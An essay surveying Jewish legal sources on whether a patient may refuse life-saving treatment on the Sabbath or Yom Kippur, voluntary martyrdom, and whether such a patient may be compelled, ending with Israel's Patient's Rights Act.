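A patient who refuses treatment probably thinks he is giving up his chance of living in exchange for keeping the Sabbath. Many people would admire this even if they would not do it themselves.

The rabbis object that a patient who refuses treatment in order to keep the Sabbath earns no merit by refusing. Simeon ben Zemach Duran, a rabbi and physician in Algiers in the early fifteenth century, told the sick not to worry about breaking the Sabbath, because the God who commanded them to keep it also commanded them to break it when a life is in danger. Hidabroot quotes him as calling this a great commandment. So the patient who refuses has not kept the Sabbath as God asked, and he has also broken the commandment to preserve his life.

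Moses Sofer said that people should be no more upset about breaking the Sabbath to save a life than about circumcising a child on it. Jews perform circumcision on the eighth day even if that day is the Sabbath. A father who put it off until Sunday would have circumcised his son late and would not have kept the Sabbath any better than his neighbors.

This argument is strongest if danger to life removes the Sabbath prohibition altogether. If danger only suspends the prohibition, the patient can reply that he is honoring a rule that still exists. Yair Bacharach, a seventeenth-century German rabbi, ruled that someone who broke the Sabbath to save a life could fast afterward in atonement, though Bacharach would not have advised it. But Shneur Zalman ruled that a person who put out a dangerous fire on the Sabbath may not do penance for it, because he or others might then be slower to put out the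 next one.

But Bacharach's penitent has already saved the life. Someone who holds that the Sabbath is merely suspended can regret having to break it and keep the breach small, but he still has to accept the treatment, because the duty to preserve life comes first on either view.

Rambam applied Ezekiel 20:25, "statutes that were not good, and ordinances whereby they should not live", to the unbelievers who forbade treating the sick on the Sabbath. Three times in the same chapter, Ezekiel describes God's laws as ones by which a person lives, and each time he goes on to mention the Sabbath. A lecturer at Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that Rambam chose the verse for this reason. On his reading, keeping the Sabbath when breaking it would save a life turns a good law into a bad one.

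Shlomo Zalman Auerbach connected such unbelievers with the patient who refuses treatment. When he heard that a sick Torah scholar insisted on fasting on Yom Kippur, Auerbach went to see him at once and told him that he obviously should not fast. The scholar insisted that he was strong enough. Auerbach replied, in Yeshivat Har Etzion's translation, "The smell of heresy, God forbid, is here."

The scholar had said only that he was strong enough to fast, which is a claim about his health and not a heresy, and he might have been right. Auerbach presumably thought that a learned man would not argue so hard about his strength unless he felt that eating on Yom Kippur was wrong even for a sick person, which was close to what the unbelievers had taught. The comparison was a severe thing to say to a sick man, but it suited this one, because a scholar trying to be especially devout would not have wanted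 to be likened to a heretic.

The Karaites, whom later writers identified with Rambam's unbelievers, did hold this view, and it caused them practical difficulties. Abraham ben Mordecai Halevi, chief rabbi of Egypt in the later seventeenth century, reported that when a Karaite woman went into labor on the Sabbath, her family called a midwife from the rabbinic community instead of a Karaite one, so that the rabbinic midwife would be the one to break the Sabbath. They then mocked rabbinic Jews for breaking it. Halevi was so offended that he forbade the midwives to go.

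According to Halevi, the Karaites taught that a person must keep the commandments even if doing so kills him. Yet they did not want their wives to die in childbirth, so they found someone else to do the forbidden work. This suggests that the stricter rule was hard to follow even for people who believed in it. Halevi's answer was no better for the women, who were in danger regardless of their husbands' views on the Sabbath.

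### Snakes and scorpions

The best evidence in the Talmud for the patient's side is an exchange about dangerous animals (Shabbat 121b). Someone recited to Rabbah son of Rav Huna, a Babylonian rabbi, a teaching that "the spirit of the pious is displeased" with a person who kills snakes or scorpions on the Sabbath. So some pious people thought it better not to break the Sabbath even when an animal might be deadly. Rabbah replied that the spirit of the sages was displeased with those pious people.

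Yeshivat Har Etzion points out that everyone in the discussion, including the pious, lets a person kill a snake that is chasing him on the Sabbath. They disagree about animals that are not attacking anyone, where it is less clear that a life is in danger. The rabbis name five creatures, including a mad dog anywhere and a snake in the Land of Israel, that a person may kill even if they are not chasing him. A cautious person could reasonably wonder whether a sleeping snake justifies breaking the Sabbath.

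A patient whose doctors say that he may die is much more like the man being chased by the snake. The pious people in the Talmud would have told him to accept treatment, so he cannot cite them to justify refusing it. The sages disapproved of these pious people even in the doubtful cases, so the passage counts further against his refusal.

Rabbah said only that the sages were displeased, while the rabbis who described the man on the riverbank called him a fool. Rabbah's milder criticism is fair, because a person who leaves a sleeping snake alone has made a debatable judgment about the danger, whereas the man on the riverbank can see that the woman is drowning.

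### Trusting God instead of doctors

Some later authorities defended the patient differently, arguing that a person who truly trusts in God does not need doctors, and so does not need anyone to break the Sabbath for him. They did not claim that the Sabbath was worth more than his life.

They took this from Nachmanides, the same authority who had denied that refusal was pious. In his commentary on Leviticus 26:11, which Fink translates, Nachmanides wrote that when the people of Israel are perfect and numerous, God keeps sickness away from them. In the age of the prophets, a righteous person who fell ill consulted a prophet instead of a physician. Nachmanides asked "what place have physicians" in the house of those who do God's will. He also noted that the rabbis say the Torah permits the physician to heal, but do not say that it permits the patient to be healed.

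One of Nachmanides's examples was Rav Joseph, a Babylonian teacher who had modestly let his colleague Rabbah become head of their academy. The Talmud says that during Rabbah's twenty-two years as head, Joseph did not even call a bloodletter to his house. Nachmanides thought God had rewarded Joseph's modesty with good health. Rashi gave a more ordinary explanation, that Joseph was too modest to summon the bloodletter and went to the man's shop instead.

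Abraham Bornstein, a Hasidic authority in nineteenth-century Poland, relied on Nachmanides to defend pious men who had died rather than break the Sabbath on a doctor's advice. But Nachmanides's commentary does not fit such men very well, because it describes people who did not use physicians at all. He wrote that God leaves those who do use them "to the accidents of nature". He did not have in mind a man who relies on his doctor during the week and on God instead on the Sabbath. The Riva was not an obvious example either, since his doctors were advising him.

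Nachmanides took a quite different view in *Torat HaAdam*, his legal work on illness and death, where he said that healing the sick is a commandment and that a competent physician who refuses to do it sheds blood. He argued that since people break the Sabbath to give medical treatment, treatment must be part of the commandment to save life. Anyone who uses the commentary to excuse a patient from treatment on the Sabbath is rejecting the practice on which Nachmanides based this argument.

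Scholars disagree about how to reconcile the two works. Isaac Arama, a fifteenth-century Spanish rabbi, thought it illogical to let the physician heal while forbidding the patient to seek a cure. *The Obligation to Heal and Patient Autonomy in Jewish Law* answers that Nachmanides never forbade it. He meant, on this reading, that people should ideally rely on God's mercy but may go to a doctor because most of them lack the faith. This position is more sensible and fits what we know of Nachmanides, who treated patients himself. His student Solomon ibn Adret reported that Nachmanides used an image of a golden lion without a tongue to cure kidney disease. But this reading still gives Bornstein some support, because a patient with no duty to seek treatment might be free to decline it.

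Ibn Adret disagreed with his teacher about the patient's duty. He ruled that people may not put themselves in danger and count on a miracle. Even the most pious person may not fill his lamp with water or wine and expect God to light it. He made an exception for perfect people such as Hanina ben Dosa, a first-century wonder-worker. In a Talmudic story, a deadly creature bit Hanina and died, but he was unharmed.

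The rabbis also had an answer for those who thought that medicine interfered with God's plans. Hidabroot retells a midrash, a rabbinic story, in which Ishmael and Akiva advise a sick man on how to recover. A bystander, who is a farmer, objects that God made the man ill and that they have no right to intervene. They ask the bystander how he dares to work the land, since God made that too. He replies that nothing will grow unless he weeds and tends it. They tell him that the body is like the field and medicine like the fertilizer.

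This answers anyone who thinks that treatment is always a sign of weak faith, since the farmer presumably trusts God for his harvest and still pulls up the weeds. It does not quite answer the person who claims to be another Hanina ben Dosa. Hayyim Joseph David Azulai, an eighteenth-century authority born in Jerusalem, replied to such a person that the most pious people of past generations went to doctors, so a patient who refuses is claiming to be greater than they were. Azulai called refusal "almost" forbidden, either because it is arrogant or because it relies on a miracle. He told patients to accept treatment while trusting in God.

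Shmuel Wosner, a leading twentieth-century authority in Israel, kept a narrow exception for people with an extremely high level of trust. The summary of Shneur Zalman's code presents this limit as agreed by everyone. Nobody in the dispute extends the permission to ordinary patients, but Yosef would not grant it to anyone. He considered the authorities who relied on Nachmanides' commentary and rejected their view entirely in *Yechaveh Da'at* (I:61).

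Yosef ruled that a patient must eat on Yom Kippur if his doctor says that fasting may endanger his life. If the patient fasts anyway, he is not being pious, and heaven will punish him for it. Yosef also wrote that it is a commandment to explain this to the patient tactfully, and that influential rabbis should do it. A patient who is afraid of sinning is more likely to believe them than his doctor or his children.

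## Whether a person may choose death when the law permits a violation

A patient who is afraid of sinning could cite Jewish history in reply to Yosef's rabbis. Jews have long honored people who died rather than break a commandment, even when the law allowed them to break it to stay alive, and several leading medieval authorities permitted that choice. If a man may let himself be killed rather than eat forbidden meat, it is not obvious why a patient sins by dying rather than letting someone light a stove on the Sabbath.

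### The people in the caves

The oldest example comes from Mattathias's revolt (1 Maccabees 2:29–41). Jews who would not obey the Seleucid king's decrees against their religion fled into the desert with their families. The king's soldiers followed, attacked on the Sabbath and offered to spare anyone who came out and obeyed. In the translation on Sefaria, the Jews answered that they would not come out or "do the king's commandment, to profane the sabbath day". They threw no stones and did not block the entrances to their caves. "Let us die all in our innocency," they said, and the soldiers killed about a thousand of them.

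Mattathias and his friends mourned the dead and decided to fight anyone who attacked them on the Sabbath. If everyone acted as the dead had, they said, the enemy would soon "root us out of the earth". They did not accuse the dead of sin. Their argument was about the survival of the Jews as a people, which leaves open whether one person may die for the Sabbath when nobody else's life depends on it.

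Later rabbinic law would have required the people in the caves to reject the soldiers' offer, because the king was trying to destroy their religion. But under that law, they were wrong to leave the caves open. Blocking the caves would not have meant obeying the king, and under the Tosefta, even a single person chased by bandits is to break the Sabbath to save himself.

### Rambam's unbelievers

The Karaites went further, if their opponents described them correctly, and applied the Sabbath restrictions even to a woman in labor. The evidence is a complaint by Abraham Halevi about Karaite families who sent for rabbinic midwives. He was not a neutral witness, but he said he had looked into the matter himself. He also wrote that the usual reason for treating outsiders, to avoid hostility, did not apply because the hostility here would come from offended rabbinic Jews.

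Rambam had such people in mind when he quoted Ezekiel's verse about "statutes that were not good" (Sabbath 2:3). He did not report their reasons, but Yeshivat Har Etzion gives two later rabbis' guesses. Isser Zalman Meltzer, a twentieth-century scholar in Jerusalem, started from Rambam's remark that the Torah's laws do not bring vengeance to the world. The unbelievers may have thought that God sent the illness as a punishment and that a ban on Sabbath treatment would further it. On this reading, Rambam answered that God does not use the commandments to kill people, even guilty ones. Issachar Tamar, a commentator on the Jerusalem Talmud, thought the unbelievers were fatalists who believed that if a man fell ill on the Sabbath, God must want him to die.

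Yoel Bin-Nun, an Israeli rabbi, similarly suggests that the ancient groups who would not fight on the Sabbath preferred to leave matters "in the hands of heaven". His suggestion does not fit the people in the caves very well. According to 1 Maccabees, they called on heaven to witness that the soldiers were killing them unjustly, and they gave loyalty to the Sabbath as their reason.

Rambam's attack also doesn't apply to everyone who might choose death. He was attacking unbelievers who thought that the law forbade treatment, but a rabbinic Jew can accept that the law permits the violation and still ask whether he may decline the permission. Sefaria's *Mishnat Eretz Yisrael on Mishnah Yoma, Appendix 1*, a modern commentary, shows why a devout person might want to decline it. The Bible tells Jews to serve God with all their heart and soul, which seems to require a readiness to die. Putting life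 ahead of the commandments comes close to admitting that this devotion has a limit.

### Grass for the cattle

Rabbinic law sometimes requires a Jew to die rather than break a commandment. The rabbis voted in Lod that a person under threat of death should break any commandment except the prohibitions on idolatry, murder and certain sexual acts. Rabbi Yohanan, a third-century teacher in Galilee, reported two further exceptions. During a religious persecution, or in front of ten Jews, a person must die rather than give way, even over something as small as how he ties his sandals.

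Both exceptions depend on what the person making the threat wants. Rava illustrated this with a man who orders a Jew to cut grass on the Sabbath or die (Sanhedrin 74b, in Sefaria's *The Limits of Pikuach Nefesh*). If the man wants the grass for his cattle, the Jew should cut it. If he wants it thrown into the river, the Jew should let himself be killed, because the man only wants him to sin.

The rabbis of Galilee used the same test with Roman officials. In the fourth century, Rabbi Yonah and Rabbi Yosi told Jews to bake bread on the Sabbath for Ursicinus, a Roman general. When Yonah's son Mana objected that this was a public violation, Yonah replied that the general only wanted warm bread and was not trying to convert anyone. Wilfand, in *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin 3:3, 21b* (2023), points out that considering the official's motive let Jews avoid martyrdom when the government's demands conflicted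 with their law.

The remaining case is a death threat made in private, outside a persecution, to force a Jew to violate an ordinary commandment. Under the law he should violate it to save his life, but the medieval authorities disagreed about whether he may choose death instead.

### The tailor in Rome

Rambam ruled that a person may not choose death when the law permits a violation. A person who dies when he should have transgressed "is held accountable for his life" (5:1, as translated in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Foundations of the Torah 5.5*). Rambam repeated the ruling three paragraphs later. But the Tosafot (Avodah Zarah 27b) wrote that a person who wants to be strict with himself may die for any commandment.

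The Tosafot relied on a story in the Jerusalem Talmud, which Posen Library's *Yerushalmi Shevi‘it* translates. Rabbi Abba bar Zemina was sewing clothes for a non-Jew in Rome. The customer offered him forbidden meat and threatened to kill him if he did not eat it. Abba refused and told the customer to go ahead and kill him. The customer then said he would have killed Abba if he had eaten, because a man should be completely a Jew or completely a non-Jew. Mana, who had objected to the baking, said that if Abba had listened to the rabbis, he would have eaten.

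Refusing saved Abba's life, but he could not have known that it would. Mana's remark supports either side. Mana may have meant that Abba broke the law, or only that the law would have allowed him to eat and he chose to do more than it required. Hezekiah da Silva, a seventeenth-century rabbi in Jerusalem, read the remark as criticism of Abba and concluded that the story counts against the Tosafot (Sefaria's *Peri Chadash on Mishneh Torah, Foundations of the Torah 5.1*).

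The Babylonian Talmud has a similar disagreement about witnesses who say they signed a false document under threat of death. Rava would believe them, but Rav Hisda would not. According to The Jewish Press (2015), some medieval commentators thought both rabbis agreed that the law allowed the witnesses to sign and that refusing would have been pious. On this view, Hisda rejected their testimony because witnesses may not testify that they fell short of piety, while Rava accepted it because they were saying only that they had done no more than the law required. If the commentators are right, both rabbis admired a choice that Rambam condemned.

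Da Silva's best argument for Rambam concerns Leviticus 18:5, the verse about living by the commandments. Both the permission to give way under threat and the rule about danger to life on the Sabbath come from this verse. On the Sabbath it imposes a duty, since according to the Jerusalem Talmud even a person who stops to ask is shedding blood. Da Silva saw no reason for the same words to grant only a permission elsewhere. He concluded that a man who dies for an ordinary commandment has broken the instruction to live.

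The argument is strong if the two situations are alike. A defender of the Tosafot has to find a difference between them or read the verse differently. Halacha2Go's *Mesiras Nefesh (Self-Sacrifice) beyond the Letter of the Law* cites a later commentator who tried to reread the verse. He wrote that a truly pious person lives by the commandments, so his life stops if someone forces him to break one. The description is moving, but it justifies dying with a verse that the rabbis used to keep people alive.

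Rambam was less severe when he wrote to victims of persecution. His *Epistle on Martyrdom* discusses Jews whose rulers were forcing them to acknowledge Muhammad as a prophet. He thought the law did not require them to die over words that nobody believed they meant. If anyone asked him, he would "tell him to confess and not choose death". Yet he also wrote that a Jew who had already died rather than confess had sanctified God's name. This is hard to reconcile with his code, though he may have wanted to avoid insulting those who had died while advising others to confess.

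### Karo's condition

Before writing his code, Joseph Karo collected the earlier opinions in a commentary (Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Yoreh De'ah 157.1*). Asher ben Jehiel, Nissim of Gerona and Isaac of Corbeil let a person choose death. Rambam did not, and Nachmanides leaned toward Rambam's view. Jeroham ben Meshullam, a fourteenth-century authority, permitted it only if the persecutor meant to make the Jew sin. In Jeroham's view, a Jew who died to deny someone a practical benefit, such as fodder for his cattle, had simply injured himself.

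Karo put Jeroham's condition into the *Shulchan Arukh* (Yoreh De'ah 157:1). *Self-Sacrifice for the Sanctification of God's Name*, an answer on an ask-the-rabbi website, translates the ruling as allowing a person threatened in private to choose death "if the non-Jew intends to turn him away from the faith". Karo therefore sided with the Tosafot when the threat is an attack on Judaism, but his wording gives no such permission when the enemy only wants his grass cut.

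Joseph Habiba, a Spanish commentator of the early fifteenth century, offered a compromise that people on both sides accepted. He agreed with Rambam that ordinary people may not choose death, but held that a great and pious man who sees his generation neglecting a commandment may die for it, to teach others to fear and love God. His example was Hananiah, Mishael and Azariah, who let Nebuchadnezzar throw them into a furnace rather than bow to his statue (Daniel 3). Habiba thought the statue was only a monument to the king, so they could have bowed, but they refused because most people mistook it for an idol.

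The exception does not help the patient much. A famous rabbi who died rather than accept Sabbath treatment would impress people, but he would teach them that the Sabbath outweighs a life, which is false in Jewish law. Segal worried that onlookers would draw that kind of mistaken lesson merely from seeing a non-Jew light the stove.

There is also a practical case for Rambam's strictness. Commentary's *Cedars of Lebanon the Laws of Martyrdom* observes that Jews had known so much martyrdom that they tried to limit their admiration for it, fearing it might encourage suicidal self-sacrifice and threaten the group's survival. Mattathias had the same fear. The rabbis also distrusted extra strictness where nobody was in danger. In Posen Library's *Yerushalmi Nedarim*, Simeon ben Lakish compares a person who vows to abstain from something to a guard who finds an empty iron collar and puts his own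 head into it.

### Tarfon on the road and Akiva in prison

In two stories about rabbis of the early second century, people who risk their lives for a detail of the law seem to receive opposite verdicts. In the first (Mishnah Berakhot 1:3), Rabbi Tarfon was traveling when the time came for the evening Shema, the daily declaration of faith. The school of Shammai required people to lie down for the evening recitation, while the school of Hillel, which the law follows, allowed any position. Tarfon lay down and put himself in danger from bandits. When he told his colleagues, they said he would have deserved to lose his life for going against the school of Hillel.

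In the second story (Eruvin 21b), Rabbi Akiva was in prison, where a man named Joshua brought him a measured amount of water each day. One day the guard poured half of it away, saying that it was too much and that Akiva might be planning to use it to dig his way out. Akiva asked for what was left so that he could wash his hands before eating, as the rabbis required. Joshua protested that there was not even enough to drink. Akiva replied that he would rather die than go against his colleagues' opinion, and he ate nothing until he had washed. The sages admired him for it and said that if he was so careful in old age and in prison, he must have been even more careful when he was young and free.

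Akiva looks like the better precedent for the patient. The guard suspected an escape and was not attacking Judaism, so Akiva's choice does not meet even Karo's condition. Akiva was not generally careless about life, either. In a dispute about two desert travelers with enough water for only one, he ruled that the owner of the water should drink it and live.

Defenders of Rambam can say that Akiva was a great man to whom Habiba's exception applied, or that he went hungry for a while and did not die of thirst. The first answer is a little convenient, since nobody in the story mentions a neglectful generation. The second has some support in the text, which records only that he would not eat before washing, but it does not explain why he talked about dying.

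The stories are easier to reconcile in light of the reasons that Akiva and the sages gave. Akiva put himself at risk to follow his colleagues' ruling. Tarfon put himself at risk to follow an opinion that his colleagues had rejected, although Hillel's school would have let him recite the prayer on his feet and keep walking. The sages were defending the accepted law both when they praised Akiva and when they rebuked Tarfon. A patient who refuses treatment on the Sabbath resembles Tarfon, though he may think he resembles Akiva, because he is risking his life for a stricter opinion when the accepted law requires him to take the treatment.

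This comparison cannot settle the dispute between Rambam and the Tosafot, because neither rabbi was ordered to sin. But it weakens the argument of a patient who cites Akiva.

### A persecutor and an illness

Some authorities who permitted voluntary martyrdom still forbade refusing treatment in a dangerous illness. Nissim of Gerona allowed a Jew under threat to die rather than break an ordinary commandment. But he also wrote that a patient who holds back after experts have told people to break the Sabbath for him is not pious and is simply shedding blood. So a person can reject Rambam's view of martyrs and still condemn the patient. Halacha2Go reports that all authorities forbid refusing such treatment, even though they disagree about martyrdom, but "all" is too strong, since its own notes cite Bornstein's defense of patients who refuse.

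Radbaz's reason, that only the martyr sanctifies God's name, can apply even when no other Jews are present. This matters because the dispute about voluntary martyrdom concerns threats made in private. In front of ten Jews, a person whose persecutor wants him to sin must die rather than sin. In private, the persecutor is still a witness. He is trying to prove that a Jew will abandon his religion to save his life, and the Jew can prove him wrong by refusing, whereas a sick person has no persecutor to prove wrong.

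The distinction therefore works well under Karo's rule, where the persecutor has to be attacking the faith. It works less well for authorities who allow a Jew to choose death even when the persecutor wants something for himself. The man who needs grass for his cattle is not attacking Judaism, and neither is an illness. Halacha2Go's notes, citing Radbaz, answer that the nations still see God's name sanctified when a Jew dies in this way. But a patient might also have non-Jewish doctors and nurses who would see how much the Sabbath meant to him. It is simpler to agree with Jeroham that the persecuted man and the patient are both only injuring themselves.

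Menachem Mendel Schneerson, the last leader of the Lubavitch Hasidim, argued that the rule for saving a patient on the Sabbath differs in kind from the rule for giving way to a threat. Halacha2Go's notes cite his argument but add that it does not seem to cover the fast of Yom Kippur or forbidden food. The argument therefore could not explain why the Riva was wrong to refuse to eat. A footnote at Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that the Riva may have been applying the Tosafists' permission to his own illness. If so, at least one member of their school did not think the permission was limited to persecution.

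One case in the Talmud seems to support dying without treatment (Avodah Zarah 27b, the page on which the Tosafot wrote their comment). A snake bit Ben Dama, the nephew of Rabbi Ishmael. In the Hebrew text in Sefaria's *Talmud Tuesdays*, Jacob of Kefar Sekhania came to cure him, but Ishmael would not allow it because Jacob belonged to a heretical sect. Ben Dama said he could prove from the Torah that the cure was permitted, but he died before he finished. Ishmael called him happy for having died in purity without breaking his colleagues' rule.

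Ben Dama is a poor model for a patient who refuses treatment, because he wanted it and his uncle stopped it. The rabbis also said that treatment by heretics was banned because heretics might draw people into their beliefs. The same fear of people changing their religion arises in a persecution, although the threat to Ben Dama's life came from a snake. An ordinary doctor who lights a lamp on the Sabbath to treat a patient is not trying to convert the patient.

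Rambam drew another distinction between illness and coercion. A person who commits idolatry under threat of death has sinned, but no court punishes him, because he acted under compulsion. A sick person who commits idolatry to cure himself incurs punishment. Commentators explained that the sick person is still in control of what he does. This distinction matters only when the cure is forbidden. Sabbath treatment is not forbidden, so the distinction gives a patient no added reason to refuse it, even if breaking the Sabbath for an illness is more voluntary than breaking it at swordpoint.

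Some cases fall between persecution and illness. Halacha2Go's notes mention a discussion of starving prisoners in the Nazi death camps who refused to eat forbidden food. Hunger acts on the body like an illness, but other people had imposed it, and the notes describe it as outside coercion. By Karo's test, it would matter whether the guards wanted the prisoners to break the dietary laws or only to starve. A prisoner could hardly be expected to know which, and he might reasonably see the whole camp as an attack on his faith.

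Menachem Mendel Schneersohn, a nineteenth-century Lubavitch leader and an ancestor of the later leader of the same name, received a question about a man who had never been circumcised because his brothers had died from the operation. The man wanted to be circumcised anyway. His case was much closer to the patient's than to the martyr's, because the danger came from his own body and nobody was threatening him. Schneersohn discussed the question at length but did not rule on it.

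## Whether a patient who refuses may be compelled

Calling a patient's refusal a sin does not by itself give others the right to treat him by force, since people commit many sins that nobody physically prevents. But the authorities who condemned the pious patient also said that others should override him, and later rabbis had to work out whether this applied to patients who refused for other reasons.

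### From sin to force

Radbaz ruled in his responsum on the patient who refused Sabbath treatment out of piety (IV:67) that people should feed the man against his will or compel him to do what the doctors ordered. *Mandatory Medical Treatment* (2023), a Reform Jewish study from the Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah, translates this only as "may be coerced", but the Hebrew verb describes putting food into someone's mouth. Radbaz gave the refusal no weight because he saw nothing in it except the loss of a life. He also repeated that the one who asks sheds blood, which suggests that the household should not stop to ask a rabbi whether it may override the patient.

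Abraham Gombiner, a seventeenth-century Polish commentator, shortened this to a rule to compel a patient who does not want the treatment. He left out the patient's reason, so his wording could also cover someone who is afraid of the surgeon. Shneur Zalman restored the reason, writing only about a patient who does not want anyone to break the Sabbath for him. Ganzfried gave ordinary households the same instruction: "we force him to accept help".

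The Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah suggests that this language served to discourage misplaced piety. That may be true, but a ruling about feeding a man against his will reads like an instruction.

*Forced Medical Treatment*, a position paper by Cherlow, Ganzel and Bruchi from Tzohar, an Israeli organization of Orthodox rabbis, describes a legal basis for using force. Preserving one's life is a commandment, and in Talmudic law a court could compel a person to perform a commandment, but courts no longer do this. Shilo Raphael, an Israeli rabbi, argued that forced treatment would require a court of three judges, and concluded that nobody can impose it today. Most authorities who discuss the question do not require a court. *The Obligation to Heal and Patient Autonomy in Jewish Law* cites Nahum Rabinovitch, who thought that present-day rabbis could use verbal persuasion at most.

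The duty to rescue is a better basis for compulsion in an emergency. A bystander does not need a drowning man's consent to save him. The Jerusalem Talmud calls it bloodshed to delay saving a life by going to ask a rabbi, and assembling three judges would take even longer. But this duty would justify force against every patient in danger, whatever his reason for refusing, and few authorities go that far.

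### Persuasion first

A modern Orthodox guide, *General Rules Regarding the Treatment of Patients*, tells people first to try to convince the patient by explaining that the Torah commands them to save life even if they have to set aside every Sabbath rule. If he still refuses, they "must act against his wishes". The guide takes this from Yehoshua Neuwirth's book on Sabbath law.

The explanation is worth trying because the patient thinks he is obeying God, and he may change his mind if he learns that God wants him to accept the treatment. In Israel, a doctor has no legal duty to tell him this. Versa's *Patient's Rights* summarizes a Supreme Court ruling that doctors must disclose medical but not religious information, so the task usually falls to a rabbi or a relative.

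In 1916 Shemuel Bornstein, a Hasidic leader in Poland, wrote to his son-in-law, who had a lung disease and apparently wanted to fast on Yom Kippur against his doctor's advice. Bornstein warned him against being "overly righteous" (in Fink's translation). He applied Duran's argument about the Sabbath to the fast, writing that God had also commanded the sick to follow medical advice and eat. He reminded the young man that he had often taught him to defer to the sages, and said that doing so now was worth more than fasting. Bornstein did not threaten him with force, and ended by telling him to eat his bread with enjoyment.

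There is time to persuade by letter when a fast is still some days away, but when a patient is bleeding on the Sabbath, there may be time for only a sentence or two while someone prepares the treatment.

### Distrust of the treatment

Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century German authority, limited Gombiner's rule to treatments that doctors had proved to work. He presumed that anything an expert prescribed was proven. Yet he wrote that nobody should force a patient who doubts the treatment, even if the patient relies only on his own knowledge. The patient's case is stronger if another doctor agrees with him or if he fears the treatment will harm him.

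The Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah considers this a contradiction, because Emden lets both the doctor and the patient decide what is proven. The contradiction may be smaller than it seems. Emden insisted on force when the injury was visible or the doctor was certain of the illness, and in such cases he would even have a limb amputated against the patient's will. The patient's doubts would then count mainly when the disease was hidden and an eighteenth-century doctor was partly guessing.

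Medicine has improved since then, so the institute concludes that a patient's private doubts should count for less. It holds that the consensus of medical experts determines which treatments are proven, and that a patient may refuse only unproven or experimental ones. Cherlow and colleagues, although Orthodox, leave the patient more freedom than the Reform institute does. They would honor a refusal based on the risks, doubts about success or fear of what life would be like afterward, even if the doctors and rabbis think the patient needs the treatment.

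Moshe Feinstein took a position between them. If a patient does not trust his doctors, people should look for one he does trust, and they may force treatment on him only if they find none and all the available doctors agree. Feinstein would also force an operation from which the patient will most likely recover. But if the surgery is very risky, the patient may choose the short life he is sure of over the chance of a longer one.

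Feinstein used "force" to mean strong pressure. He ruled out holding down a competent adult and pushing something down his throat, and he warned that coercion could damage a patient's health. So "we force him" permits much less in his responsa than in Radbaz's.

### Unwillingness to go on living

Shlomo Zalman Auerbach considered the case of a man with diabetes who had already lost his sight and one leg. The other leg was infected, and the doctors agreed that he would die unless they amputated it. He refused. Auerbach ruled that nobody should force him to have the operation or try to change his mind, because the surgery was dangerous, would not cure the diabetes, and would leave him without legs. Auerbach still required people to give such a patient food and oxygen, even against his will.

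Feinstein was stricter. According to Cherlow and colleagues, he would force treatment on a patient who refused it out of fear of a disability, if the danger of refusing was clear, or on one who had lost hope and was obviously acting foolishly. Yitzchok Zilberstein, an Israeli authority, thought that a duty to heal always includes a duty to force, and tried to show that both Feinstein and Auerbach agreed. His reading of Auerbach is difficult to accept unless there was no duty to amputate in Auerbach's case.

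The sources therefore support force most clearly when a patient refuses treatment because of a religious scruple, and much less when he distrusts the treatment. If he no longer wants to live, whether he may be forced depends on the reason. Cherlow and colleagues permit force under Jewish law if he has simply lost the will to live and his objections are baseless. Shaul Yisraeli would let a patient refuse an operation if he was likely to keep suffering afterward.

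### A duty on the doctor or on the patient

Some rabbis doubted that a patient has any duty to accept treatment. In his commentary on the Mishnah, Rambam derived the doctor's duty to heal from the law of lost property, since a doctor who heals someone restores his health to him. Fink points out that this does not oblige the patient to seek treatment or follow advice.

The comparison with property may weaken even the doctor's duty, because a finder does not have to return something its owner deliberately threw away. In *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* (on Sefaria), J. David Bleich reports that Rabbi Mordechai Halperin tentatively suggested, based on the law of lost property, that there may be no duty to rescue someone who would remain mentally incompetent. One could similarly argue that a patient who refuses treatment has abandoned his life.

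However, a person does not own his life as he owns a coat. Shlomo Yosef Zevin, an Israeli scholar, denied that people own their bodies at all, and Yisraeli thought that they share ownership with God. The command not to stand idly by also has no exception for abandoned property. A patient who refuses treatment because of the Sabbath cannot rely on Rambam, who forbade dying to avoid a permitted violation.

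The most permissive ruling came from Shemuel Bornstein's grandfather, Zeev Nachum Bornstein. In 1873 he considered a patient whose doctors had told him to drink forbidden milk, and concluded that the patient could refuse. The patient did not need to be especially pious, because trusting God in this one matter made him righteous enough. Bornstein added that doctors habitually did harm, and that his ruling was theoretical and not meant to be followed in practice. Fink objects that Bornstein ignored Rambam and several other authorities who favored treatment. Bornstein's low opinion of doctors was more reasonable in 1873 than it would be now.

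Reform rabbis give more weight to the patient's wishes for a different reason: Reform Judaism places great value on personal autonomy, according to a responsum from the CCAR, the American Reform rabbis' association. CCAR's *An Elderly Patient who Refuses Dialysis* (1988) concerns an 83-year-old widow with kidney failure and heart disease. She had refused dialysis eight years earlier, and a doctor now wanted to impose it on her. The rabbis answered that the doctor had done his duty by suggesting it.

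The rabbis relied partly on the verse about the heart knowing its own bitterness. This is a weak argument for letting the patient refuse dialysis, since the Talmud used the verse to help patients who wanted to eat. Their stronger argument was that dialysis might prolong her life only a little, with pain and a loss of dignity. Washofsky's *Medical frontiers in Jewish law* describes a similar limit, under which the duty to treat lasts only while treatment offers a reasonable chance of success.

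### The Israeli Patient's Rights Act

Israel's *Patient's Rights Act* (1996) forbids treatment without informed consent, but section 15(2) makes an exception for some patients who refuse treatment. The patient must be in grave danger and need the treatment soon. An ethics committee must confirm that he has received the information he needs, that the treatment should significantly improve his condition, and that there are reasonable grounds to think he will consent afterward.

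The committee has five members: a chair qualified to be a District Court judge, two specialist doctors from different fields, a psychologist or social worker, and a representative of the public or a religious authority. If they cannot meet in time, the District Court can decide instead. Glick's *The morality of coercion* defends the exception as a middle road. He was responding to a doctor who had "intimidated" a competent elderly widow into accepting treatment for a huge ulcerated tumor, and he congratulated the doctor.

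The third condition has a parallel in the Tosefta (Shekalim 1:6), which compares collecting the compulsory Temple tax to a doctor cutting into a patient's injured leg by force to heal him. The tax paid for sacrifices, and a sacrifice bought with money given unwillingly is invalid. According to *The Obligation to Heal and Patient Autonomy in Jewish Law*, commentators concluded that the taxpayers must have consented later, once they understood the benefit. Halperin inferred from this that people may force treatment on a patient only if they expect him to agree in the end that he needed it.

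This condition is hard to apply to the pious patient. If he has misunderstood the law, he may be grateful once a rabbi explains it, but the rabbi could have done so before the treatment. If he has heard the explanation and still refuses, he seems less likely to consent afterward. Radbaz would treat him anyway, but an Israeli committee would need a reason to expect him to change his mind. It might have one if he wants to live and objects mainly to giving permission himself.

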